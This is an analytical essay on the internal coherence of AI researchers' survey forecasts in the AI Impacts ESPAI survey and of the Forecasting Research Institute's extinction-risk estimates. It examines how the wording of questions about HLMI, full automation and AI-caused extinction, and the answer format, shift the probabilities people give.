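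If the warm-up is the cause, the FAOL date is arguably the more considered one. But respondents looking for the hardest job might think of priests and judges. A human may be preferable in those jobs just for being human, which the instructions tell respondents to ignore. The jobs respondents named make this less likely. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many respondents seem to have named jobs rather like their own.

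Swapping the preliminary questions would test this. One random group would name the hardest task they can think of before forecasting HLMI, and another would forecast FAOL without any preliminary questions.

#### Feasible or adopted

Misreading the FAOL question as one about adoption could explain the entire gap in the typical answer only if respondents expected employers to go about 50 years without adopting machines that are better and cheaper at everything. By the counting argument, at least a third of the sample would also have to have misread the question, despite an explicit instruction.

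The forecast for truck drivers also counts against the idea that respondents misread the question as asking when machines would actually replace workers. The survey's chart of 50% dates shows truck driver between two tasks that are each forecast to be 12 years away. Replacing every truck driver within 12 years would be remarkably quick, so respondents seem to have been thinking about what machines could do. The misreading might still be more common for "all occupations", since that phrase suggests mass unemployment more than "truck driver" does.

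AI Impacts could ask on the same page when machines could do every job and when employers will have handed most jobs over to them. Respondents could then forecast adoption separately from feasibility. If the feasibility date moved decades closer, misreading of the original question would explain much of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

#### Physical work

The name "high-level machine intelligence" may make people think of desk work. If the HLMI group left out plumbing and surgery while the FAOL group included them, the gap between their forecasts would measure how far they expect robots to lag behind software.

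Physical work may push FAOL back somewhat, but the survey's forecasts for it are too early for it to be the reason respondents put FAOL 93 years away. They gave machines an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years and of folding laundry within ten. They expected surgeons to be automated later than HLMI, which fits the explanation, but the occupation they put last of the four was AI researcher, whose work is mostly done at a computer. Adding a sentence to the HLMI question saying that physical tasks count would settle the matter.

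#### Testing them together

A single survey could test all four explanations. AI Impacts would randomly include or omit each of four changes, making 16 versions of the questionnaire: the instruction about science, the search for a hardest case, the separate question about adoption, and the sentence about physical work. With 2,488 respondents, the number who answered one of the two questions in 2023, each version would get only about 155 answers, but each change could still be tested by comparing two groups of over 1,200 people. If the task and occupation wordings also alternated at random, any remaining gap would come from the words themselves.

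Earlier surveys hint that the word "profession" does not produce late dates on its own. Grace and colleagues based their HLMI question on an earlier survey, which defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Surveys before 2016 gave median dates no later than 2050. However, "most" is a lower bar than "all", and it doesn't require people to think about the hardest job.

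### A set and its members

By the same rule about parts and wholes, the forecast for HLMI should be no earlier than the latest forecast for any single task or occupation.

| Milestone (2023) | Years until a 50% chance | Consistent with 24 years for HLMI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wire a new house | 17 | yes |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 | yes |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 22 | yes |
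| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 27 | no |
| Surgeon | more than 27 | no |
| AI researcher | later than surgeon | no |

Grace and colleagues show the last two dates only as points on a chart, but the chart lists the milestones in order and puts FAOL after all four occupations, as it should.

The three passes are not very impressive. If machines have an independent 50% chance of being able to do each of two hard tasks by 2045, they have a 25% chance of being able to do both by then. With many hard tasks, the date by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do all of them should be well after the date for the hardest one, unless all the tasks become possible at about the same time. The HLMI group put the date for every task that humans do only two years after the date for proving publishable theorems.

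#### Mathematical problems

The milestone for long-standing problems asks for a system that, given a list such as the Millennium Prize problems, solves one without further human input. At 27 years against 24 for HLMI it breaks the rule, but only just, and there are several innocent explanations. (Events since 2023 can test how accurate the mathematical forecasts were, but coherence only concerns their order.)

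Chance is one possible explanation. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for publishable theorems, the margin of error was about seven years in either direction, partly because the 2022 sample was small.

The instruction about science could also explain the difference, since the task questions don't include it. The probability of HLMI by year 27 is perhaps 53%, so a chance of disruption of about one in twenty would be enough to lower the probability for the mathematical problem to 50%. This explanation is more plausible here than for FAOL, where it required a 60% chance of disaster.

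The definitions of success also differ. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once a top lab could manage it in under a year, whereas HLMI is defined by comparing machines with human workers on both quality and cost. By 2023, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A machine could be better and cheaper than every living mathematician and still fail to solve any of the others. HLMI therefore does not strictly imply success on this milestone, and the rule about members of a set does not quite apply.

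For ordinary tasks, the feasibility definition makes the check easier to pass. A lab might fold laundry by machine at a thousand dollars a shirt, which would make the task feasible but would not count toward HLMI. One reader of AI Impacts' announcement complained that a "feasible" system could cost millions of dollars and exist only at top labs. Respondents should therefore expect ordinary tasks to become feasible before HLMI, possibly years before, and forecasts in that order are only weak evidence that their answers are coherent.

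#### AI researchers

The occupation of AI researcher is a better test because its definition sets the same standard as HLMI. Both definitions require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, make the same exception for human advantages, and tell respondents to think about feasibility. Under this wording, machines cannot meet the standard for every task while AI researchers are still ahead at their own job.

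Since the first edition, respondents have predicted that their own job will be automated well after HLMI arrives. Grace and colleagues broke down the 2016 forecasts by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years and of automated AI research within 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. According to AI Impacts, the predicted date for automating AI research moved about 25 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it is still later than the date for HLMI.

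In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected FAOL after 104 years, five years before the automation of AI researchers, even though FAOL includes that occupation. The survey received only 97 answers about FAOL worldwide, so a few respondents or badly fitting curves could have caused this. The gaps of 50 and 79 years between HLMI and the automation of AI researchers are much harder to attribute to noise.

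The late date for AI researchers also narrows down the explanations for FAOL. Respondents gave this date before they were asked to name a hardest occupation, so searching for one can't explain it. Physical work has little to do with it either. Apart from disruption and misreading, the remaining explanation is that respondents were thinking about one particular job that they know very well. An AI researcher can list a dozen parts of the work that machines do badly, from choosing a question to noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. "Every task" includes these parts but doesn't bring them to mind. If this is right, many people in the HLMI group would have given later dates had they first thought about their own work.

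### Answers that fit together

Some related questions get consistent answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that technological progress then becomes dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers in 2023 were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, as in 2016 and 2022. A separate group estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", with medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Both pairs are consistent because the probability does not fall as the deadline moves later.

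However, this test is easy to pass. The two blanks are one above the other, so respondents can see the mistake if they write a smaller number in the second.

A third group provides a slightly harder test. They judged an argument that automated research could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and their median answer was that it had an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. Five years lies between two and thirty, and an even chance lies between 20% and 80%. The match is loose, since an argument that something *could* happen may be correct even if it never does. Still, three groups of about 300 people gave answers that are at least compatible.

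The answers about professions also allow a rough check on the FAOL forecast. They give a 60% chance that machines will be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Combined with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, this implies at least a 30% chance of such machines by 2077. These machines would certainly achieve FAOL, so the chance of FAOL by 2077 should be at least as high. The FAOL curve, which passes 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, is at about a third in 2077, which is barely high enough. It should be much higher, because being vastly better than people is a far more demanding standard than being better and cheaper. The calculation combines a median with an average and assumes that the date of HLMI doesn't affect what follows, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful.

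### Which date readers see

Grace and colleagues give dates for both HLMI and FAOL in their abstract, but most people who cite a date from the survey give only one. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Seven articles are a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. If authors who report a single date picked it by tossing a coin, all six articles would give the same one about 3% of the time. The authors may have chosen HLMI because it comes first in the abstract, has more than twice as many answers, and resembles what other surveys ask about, rather than because its date suits their argument. Still, several of the six papers are about existential risk or transformative AI, which an early date makes more pressing, and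 their readers would not learn that a differently worded question had given 2116.

News coverage can also mislead by putting dates for different probabilities side by side. VentureBeat put the 50% chance of HLMI in its headline. The article gives 2047 as the year for that chance, then gives 2037 for full automation of occupations, which is the year for a 10% chance. Both figures are correct, but a reader who skims the years could think that AI researchers expect machines to take over every job a decade before they can do every task.

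## Three wordings of the extinction question

The rule that a part cannot be more likely than the whole applies to risks as well as dates. AI Impacts also asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the answers break the rule in two ways. Respondents gave a higher probability to AI causing such a disaster through loss of control than to AI causing one for any reason. They also gave the disaster a higher probability than "extremely bad" outcomes as a whole, although the survey uses extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

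### What each group read

In 2016 the survey mentioned extinction only as that example. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that the level of badness seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so the 2022 edition added two explicit questions. A third followed in 2023. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the deadline:

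- The general wording gives the cause as "future AI advances".
- The loss-of-control wording gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year wording is the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

| Wording | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% |
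| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% |
| 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |

If people lose control of AI systems and this destroys humanity, then AI advances have destroyed humanity. AI Impacts therefore called the loss-of-control event "necessarily less probable" when it published the 2022 results. It should be a good deal less probable, because AI could also cause extinction while someone is fully in control of it. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents about worrying scenarios in 2023, 73% reported substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the mean and median estimates were higher for the loss-of-control wording than for the broader one.

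### Is the gap larger than chance?

In 2022 each wording had fewer than 170 answers, and AI Impacts reasonably listed noise as one possible explanation. The published means and standard deviations are enough to test it. The standard error of a difference between two random groups is the square root of the sum of their variances, each divided by the number of answers:

- 2022: √(22.1²/149 + 26.2²/162) = √(3.3 + 4.2), or about 2.7 points
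- 2023: √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = √(0.40 + 1.02), or about 1.2 points

The 2022 difference was 4.8 points, or 1.75 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about 8% of the time, so noise was a fair explanation. The 2023 difference was smaller, at 3.2 points, but was 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Averaging the two years, weighted by precision, gives a gap of 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, which noise does not explain well.

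The test can also understate the inconsistency, because answers fail it only when they rate the part likelier than the whole. Suppose respondents believe that a quarter of the risk comes from misuse and other causes that don't involve losing control. A coherent group that answered 16.2% to the general wording would then answer about 12% to the loss-of-control wording, and the real inconsistency would be about 7 points.

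The 100-year wording passes, since its mean is 1.8 points below that of the general wording (standard error 1.1), which is the right direction. Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine tenths of the risk falls in the next century, a sensible view for people who expect HLMI by 2047. But a group that skimmed over the words "within the next 100 years" would give nearly the same answers, so passing doesn't show that respondents took the deadline into account. A ten-year deadline would be a harder test, since the answers should then be much lower.

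### Medians that sit on round numbers

The loss-of-control problem looks worse in the medians than in the means, since 10% is twice 5%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, calls the answers "a direct contradiction" but warns against reading much into the doubling. People who think the risk is around 7% almost always round to 5% or 10%, so the median is unlikely to fall in between.

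In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general wording, 51% for the loss-of-control wording and 41% for the 100-year wording. The median is the middle person's answer, and many answers were exactly 5% or 10%. The four-point difference between the general and loss-of-control wordings was therefore enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, because it raised the share answering 10% or more above half.

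A larger shift in answers can leave the median unchanged. The share for the 100-year wording is six points below that for the general wording, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, yet both medians are 5%. Comparing only the medians would suggest that the deadline made no difference and that naming loss of control doubled the estimated risk, but the deadline moved more people across the 10% line than naming loss of control did. Mowshowitz suggests a "real" median of about 8%. Medians can mislead in the same way when comparing groups of respondents, such as those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, whose median was 10%, and those from Europe and North America, whose median was 5%.

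But the loss-of-control effect extends beyond people hesitating between 5% and 10%. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points for the general wording and 29 for loss of control. Since people tend to give round numbers, those ranges probably run from 1% to 20% and from 1% to 30%. If so, the wording made little difference to people who think the risk is tiny but a large difference to people who are already worried.

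### Why naming a cause might raise the answer

#### The conjunction fallacy

AI Impacts and Mowshowitz both point to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture, and Linda's description fits a feminist better than a bank teller.

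Another of their experiments is closer to the AI survey, because it used experts and gave each group only one version of the question. At a forecasting congress in 1982, some participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% without the invasion and 0.47% with it. A suspension is hard to picture without a cause, and the invasion provides one. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may likewise provide a cause for extinction.

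The AI researchers' mean rose by only a fifth, though, while the forecasters' estimate more than tripled. One possible reason is that most AI researchers already think of loss of control when they read about extinction, so naming it adds little to their estimates.

#### Support theory

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A)), where s is a description's support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. Spelling out what a description includes raises its support by bringing to mind evidence that people would otherwise overlook. In one of the paper's studies, people gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When others judged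 heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three probabilities added up to 73%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general wording produces 16 units of support for extinction and 84 against, which gives an answer of 16%. If naming loss of control raises the support for extinction to 20 units and the support against it stays at 84, the answer becomes 20/104, or 19%.

Both explanations predict the same pattern, but they have different implications for which answer to trust. If a vivid story misled the loss-of-control group, 19.4% is too high, but if the general group failed to think of an important cause, 16.2% is too low and would rise if the question listed several causes. Mowshowitz raises both possibilities, asking whether the mention of control biased people or made them think about what could happen. Forecasters cannot tell from the two means which explanation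 is right, and a simple average is not obviously better than either figure.

#### Reading the two causes differently

Respondents may also have understood the questions in ways that make their answers compatible. "AI advances" sounds like research progress, and a respondent could think that progress itself doesn't kill anyone. If an army connected an AI system to its weapons and could not switch it off, this respondent would blame the army. They would count the disaster under "human inability to control" but not under "future AI advances", so the first category would not be a subset of the second.

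The loss-of-control wording is also ambiguous. "What probability do you put on X causing Y" can mean the chance that X happens and causes Y, or the chance that X causes Y once X has happened. For the general wording, the two readings give nearly the same answer because AI will certainly advance. But it is very uncertain whether humans will be unable to control it. A respondent who thinks there is a 50% chance of losing control, and a 30% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 15%, but could honestly answer 30% under the second reading.

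If all the risk came from loss of control and the misreading doubled a person's answer, one respondent in five making this mistake would be enough to raise the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. If a quarter of the risk had other causes, three in five would have to make it, which is much harder to believe.

New wordings could separate these explanations. If people read the general wording as a question about research, changing "AI advances" to "AI systems" should close the gap. Asking for the chance "that humans lose control of AI and that this causes" extinction would rule out the conditional reading. A wording about deliberate misuse would show whether naming any cause raises the answer or only naming loss of control does.

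### Five outcomes that must add up to 100%

Nearly everyone in the survey also answered the long-run question, which asks respondents to divide 100% among five impacts of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the mean for the general extinction wording was 16.2%, even though that wording covers fewer kinds of disaster. A lasting worldwide dictatorship run by humans, for example, would arguably be extremely bad without being extinction or anything close to it. The long-run question also has respondents assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise their answer if it changes it at all. The 7-point gap is more than twice the one between the general and loss-of-control wordings, and even the 100-year wording has a mean 5 points above the one for "extremely bad". Chance can't explain the 7-point gap, since the standard error of the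 general wording's mean is 0.6 points and the long-run question had 2,704 answers.

Because the medians for the two questions are close (both are 5%), Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" answers may refer to extinction or permanent disempowerment. But the mean for extinction or disempowerment is higher than the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, a category that should include both.

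#### The number of boxes

One possible explanation is that answers depend on how many categories the questioner offers, as Fox and Clemen (2005) showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They propose that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories, then adjust too little toward what they believe. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

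Dividing the probability equally among five outcomes puts 20% on "extremely bad". The extinction questions in effect have two outcomes, extinction or no extinction, so an equal division puts 50% on extinction. Starting from either figure raises a low estimate, and starting from 50% raises it more. If we assume the final answer is a weighted average of the equal division and the person's real belief, we can solve for the weight. A weight of 24% on the equal division and a real belief of 5.5% give 9% with five outcomes (0.24 × 20 + 0.76 × 5.5) and 16.2% with two (0.24 × 50 + 0.76 × 5.5).

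The fit is exact because two unknowns can always match two numbers. Other results count against it. If everyone answered this way, no answer to an extinction question could be below 12%, but at least half the sample said 5% or less. The 2022 survey used the same five boxes, and its mean was 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general wording. Fitting those means lowers the weight on the equal division to 6% and raises the real belief to about 14%. The number of boxes can therefore explain the gap only if some people are strongly drawn toward an equal division and most are not drawn toward it at all.

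I find a related explanation more convincing. Someone who wants to put 50% on "extremely bad" has to divide the other half among four outcomes, all listed on the page. According to support theory, listing the alternatives to disaster separately makes them seem more likely. This should mainly lower high estimates, which fits the data. One respondent in ten gave 25% or more to "extremely bad" outcomes, while the top quarter of answers to the general extinction wording probably starts at about 20%.

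None of this explains why the gap was under 2 points in 2022. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023, while the means for extinction hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions for 2023, which may have contributed to the drop.

A simple experiment could measure how the categories affect the answers. AI Impacts would give half the respondents the usual five categories, and for the other half it would split "extremely bad" into human extinction, permanent disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes. Coherent respondents would give those three a total of about 9%, but if Fox and Clemen are right, the total would be higher.

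### Checking each person's answers

The three extinction wordings went to different people, but those people were also asked the long-run question, so researchers can check whether each person's answers to the two questions are coherent. In 2023, 2,704 of the 2,778 respondents answered the long-run question and 2,637 answered one of the extinction wordings, so at least 2,563 answered both. AI Impacts has published their anonymized answers.

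The basic check counts how many respondents gave extinction a higher probability than "extremely bad" outcomes. A lower probability for extinction is consistent, because other outcomes can be extremely bad too. But a higher one is not always a contradiction, because the long-run question assumes HLMI and the extinction questions do not. By the law of total probability, the overall probability a respondent gives to AI-caused extinction should be a weighted average of their probabilities with and without HLMI.

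If extinction always counts as extremely bad, the person's "extremely bad" answer is an upper limit on the chance of extinction with HLMI. Their answers to the extinction questions could still be higher without contradiction, because those questions also count extinction without HLMI, which the long-run question leaves out. For example, a less capable AI might help someone build a pathogen that kills everyone before HLMI arrives.

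A respondent's HLMI forecast limits how much the loophole can explain. The invented respondent Ana gives HLMI a 90% chance within 50 years, which leaves at most 10% for futures without it. Suppose she gives "extremely bad" outcomes 5% and extinction 10%. Futures with HLMI can contribute at most 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, to her extinction figure. The other 5.5% must come from futures without HLMI, so more than half of those would have to end in AI-caused extinction. That view is odd but coherent. If she had answered 15% for extinction, her answers would be incoherent, because futures with and without HLMI can add up to at most 14.5%.

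A researcher could apply this stricter test to the 1,714 people who gave usable forecasts for HLMI, but it would need some tolerance for mismatched answers. Those forecasts assume that science continues undisrupted, and an early AI catastrophe would disrupt it. A few respondents may regard permanent disempowerment under benevolent AI as only "on balance bad". Others may have changed their minds during the survey, since the extinction question comes at the end, after about half the sample had rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve.

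Grace and colleagues compare only group figures for the two questions. They report that 38% of people gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 10%, and between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave extinction at least 10%. By the same counting argument as for the dates, at least 9% of those who read the general wording must have given extinction 10% or more and "extremely bad" outcomes less than 10%, ignoring sampling error. The minimum is 13% for the loss-of-control wording and 3% for the 100-year wording. The individual answers would give the actual shares, which could be several times larger. They would also show whether a few people gave two very different answers or many people gave answers that differed by a few points.

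### Do the versions agree on at least 5%?

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the differences do not change the main result. Extinction within 100 years and extinction through loss of control are both special cases of extinction from AI, so someone who gives either one at least 5% must give the general event at least 5% too. In all three random groups, at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. So the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or higher.

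This argument assumes that people would give the overall risk at least as high a probability as loss of control, which is only part of it. The loss-of-control answers show that, as a group, they do not. Some of those who gave 5% to loss of control might well have given less to the general wording. The conclusion doesn't depend on their answers, though, because half the sample answered the general wording, which covers the overall risk directly, and the median answer was 5%.

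Grace also shows that the 5% median was not due to respondents who were especially worried about AI. The median for extinction was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the least concerned people had dropped out or skipped the question, the true median would, on the most pessimistic assumptions, be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

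The long-run question supports Grace's argument less than the FAQ implies by counting it among four questions with similar answers. Its 5% is conditional on HLMI existing. A respondent who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing, and "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance if it does, is committed to only a 3% chance of such outcomes from HLMI. Grace's argument also needs a lower bound on extinction risk, but because "extremely bad" outcomes need not involve extinction, the long-run question gives only an upper bound on the risk after HLMI.

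The result also depends on the survey. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2019, from a similar but not identical question. All the ESPAI versions ask for a percentage, and answers given as odds suggest that this format may inflate small probabilities. If it does, it would inflate them in every version, so agreement between the versions would not be evidence against inflation.

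Even if we accept the figure, it covers more than extinction. Grace concedes that respondents may have been thinking mostly of other disasters, since the questions include permanent disempowerment and some people wrote in risks other than extinction. The survey supports the claim that about half of AI researchers, when asked for a percentage, put at least a 5% chance on AI destroying or permanently disempowering humanity. The answers don't show how much of that 5% is for extinction alone.

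## Extinction risk as a percentage and as one in so many

All the extinction questions in ESPAI ask for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. Their median estimate was 5% when they gave a percentage. When the same people filled in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

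With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 530.

### The tournament behind the experiment

The public survey was a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023), 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, took part. They first gave forecasts in private, then debated them in online teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

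The experts are a convenience sample, not a random one, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Extinction from AI is a common concern in that movement.

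The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the expert and superforecaster medians for catastrophe and extinction, and Karger gives the rest in the interview. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of people within five years.

| Median chance by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction, any cause | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% | 3% |
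| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, as a percentage | not given | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as 1 in X | not given | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in months of debate. The experts initially put the risk of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap in percentage points had narrowed by the end, but the experts' figure was still about eight times higher.

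### Are the nested answers coherent?

Extinction from AI is a special case of extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Extinction by 2100 is also a special case of catastrophe, though this is less obvious because a catastrophe has to happen within five years. Without a catastrophe, the population would fall by at most a tenth in any five years. At least about a fifth of it would then be left in 2100, and the tournament counted only a fall to about 5,000 people as extinction.

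The medians in the table obey both rules. The experts' medians for AI and for all causes aren't strictly comparable, because the 3% comes from AI experts and the 6% from experts in every field. The superforecasters' medians are a better test. Those for AI, nuclear war (0.074%) and engineered pathogens (0.01%) add up to less than half of the 1% for all causes. The gap isn't a contradiction, since there are other causes and medians need not add up. Individual forecasters may still have broken the rules.

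The public's answers look coherent within each format. The median for AI risk is 40% of the total in the percentage format and 50% in the odds format, so AI's share is similar in both. But the total is 750,000 times lower in the odds format, and readers can see that inconsistency only by comparing the two.

### Two changes at once

In the first survey, the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages. It recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The institute then went back to the same people with a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates as 1 in X.

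The experiment asked about extinction from all causes and from AI alone, though some accounts describe only one of these questions. Estimates fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for all causes and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for AI alone.

The answer scale and the examples changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Everyone also gave percentages first, and a person who is asked the same question again, this time beside a list of rare events, may conclude that the first answer was too high. A control group that answered the percentage question twice would have measured the effect of repetition.

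The median can also drop a long way when only a few people change their minds, if the sample is split almost evenly between people who see a real risk and people who see practically none. Karger says that people changed their answers a lot, but the two medians don't show how many did.

One reader of the institute's announcement proposed the two missing conditions. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5 or a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The first group should give tiny probabilities if the examples caused the drop, and the second group should give them if the scale caused it.

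Experiments on ordinary hazards suggest that both the response scale and the comparison risks shown with it affect estimates. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, had people estimate unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing comparison risks did not weaken that effect. But the comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less. This is some evidence that examples help, though only for hazards whose true frequency is known.

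Karger's team also repeated the public survey without the rarest examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction is as unlikely as anything the researchers could name, in which case their answers depended on which examples the researchers listed. The figure of 1 in 15 million is therefore no more reliable as a measure of belief than the 5%.

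### Why small probabilities are hard to ask about

Most people rarely need to tell one in ten thousand from one in a million. According to Morris, people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. If so, asking about extinction risk raises the estimate in either format.

Respondents answering in percentages are also tempted to use whole numbers. The smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times too high for someone who means one in a million. An error that large would invalidate any calculation that depends on ratios between small risks, but it hardly affects an average. If a third of respondents wrote 1% and meant practically zero, the mean would be too high by a third of a percentage point.

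People may also choose a number for how it sounds. Another reader of the announcement observed that 0.1% feels low and one in a thousand feels high, although they are equal. Karger describes a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and then put it at about 15%. Similarly, some survey respondents may well write 5% to mean "very unlikely".

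Examples give people a sense of scale, and they can raise estimates as well as lower them. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger recalled as the answer. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how researchers can test a format on events whose frequency they know. Karger described a larger experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early answers from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others.

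Some people also say 50% when they mean that they don't know. Suppose a tenth of those who read ESPAI's general extinction wording did this. They would contribute 5 points to its 16.2% mean, and everyone else would average about 12%. Without them, the median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5% by Grace's figures. So this habit could noticeably inflate the mean without changing the median.

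### Grace's reply

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who answer 5% really mean a tiny probability.

Someone whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, probably not 5%. Rounding therefore seems unlikely to explain a 5% answer, but some people may pick a percentage because it sounds small. The public sample also had a median of 5%, which fell to 1 in 15 million when the same people answered in the form "one in so many".

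Grace also points to the rest of the answers. If people who answered 5% meant less than 1%, it is unclear what the many who answered 10% or 50% meant. It would be strange if a large share of researchers sincerely believed in a risk above 10% while almost nobody believed in one around 5%. This argument is strong for the mean. In 2023, 47% of those who read the general wording answered 10% or more. At least half the group answered 5% or less, but these answers add little to the mean. Even if all of these respondents meant zero, the mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 13%.

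The median is less protected, because if the 53% who answered below 10% all meant a microscopic probability, the median would be microscopic too. Grace is right that such a gap in the middle of the answers would be odd. But the argument depends on taking the higher answers at face value, and Khan's 15% is a reason not to do so in every case.

The FAQ adds that, to Grace's knowledge, the effect had appeared only once. That is fair for a drop of this size, but Persoskie and Downs had already found that the choice of scale matters for rare hazards. The FAQ also says that answers in odds might not be more reliable, which is well supported by how some respondents followed the list of examples.

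Finally, Grace argues that if considering rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI's effects on society should give lower numbers. Their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it, and thinking about AI doesn't give them practice at estimating small probabilities.

Another measure of skill from the tournament gives the opposite result. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares participants by how well they predicted other people's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put extinction from all causes at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Part of the gap may arise simply because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who believes the risk is 32% will guess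 too high for everybody else. A later check by the Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

The superforecasters' answers are better evidence for Grace's side. They have practice with probabilities, and their median of 0.38% for AI shows they were willing to use fractions of a percent. That is about 1 in 260, well below the experts' 3% but more than 100,000 times the public's 1 in 30 million. If everyone who is good with small numbers privately believed the risk was one in many millions, this group's median should have been much closer to that.

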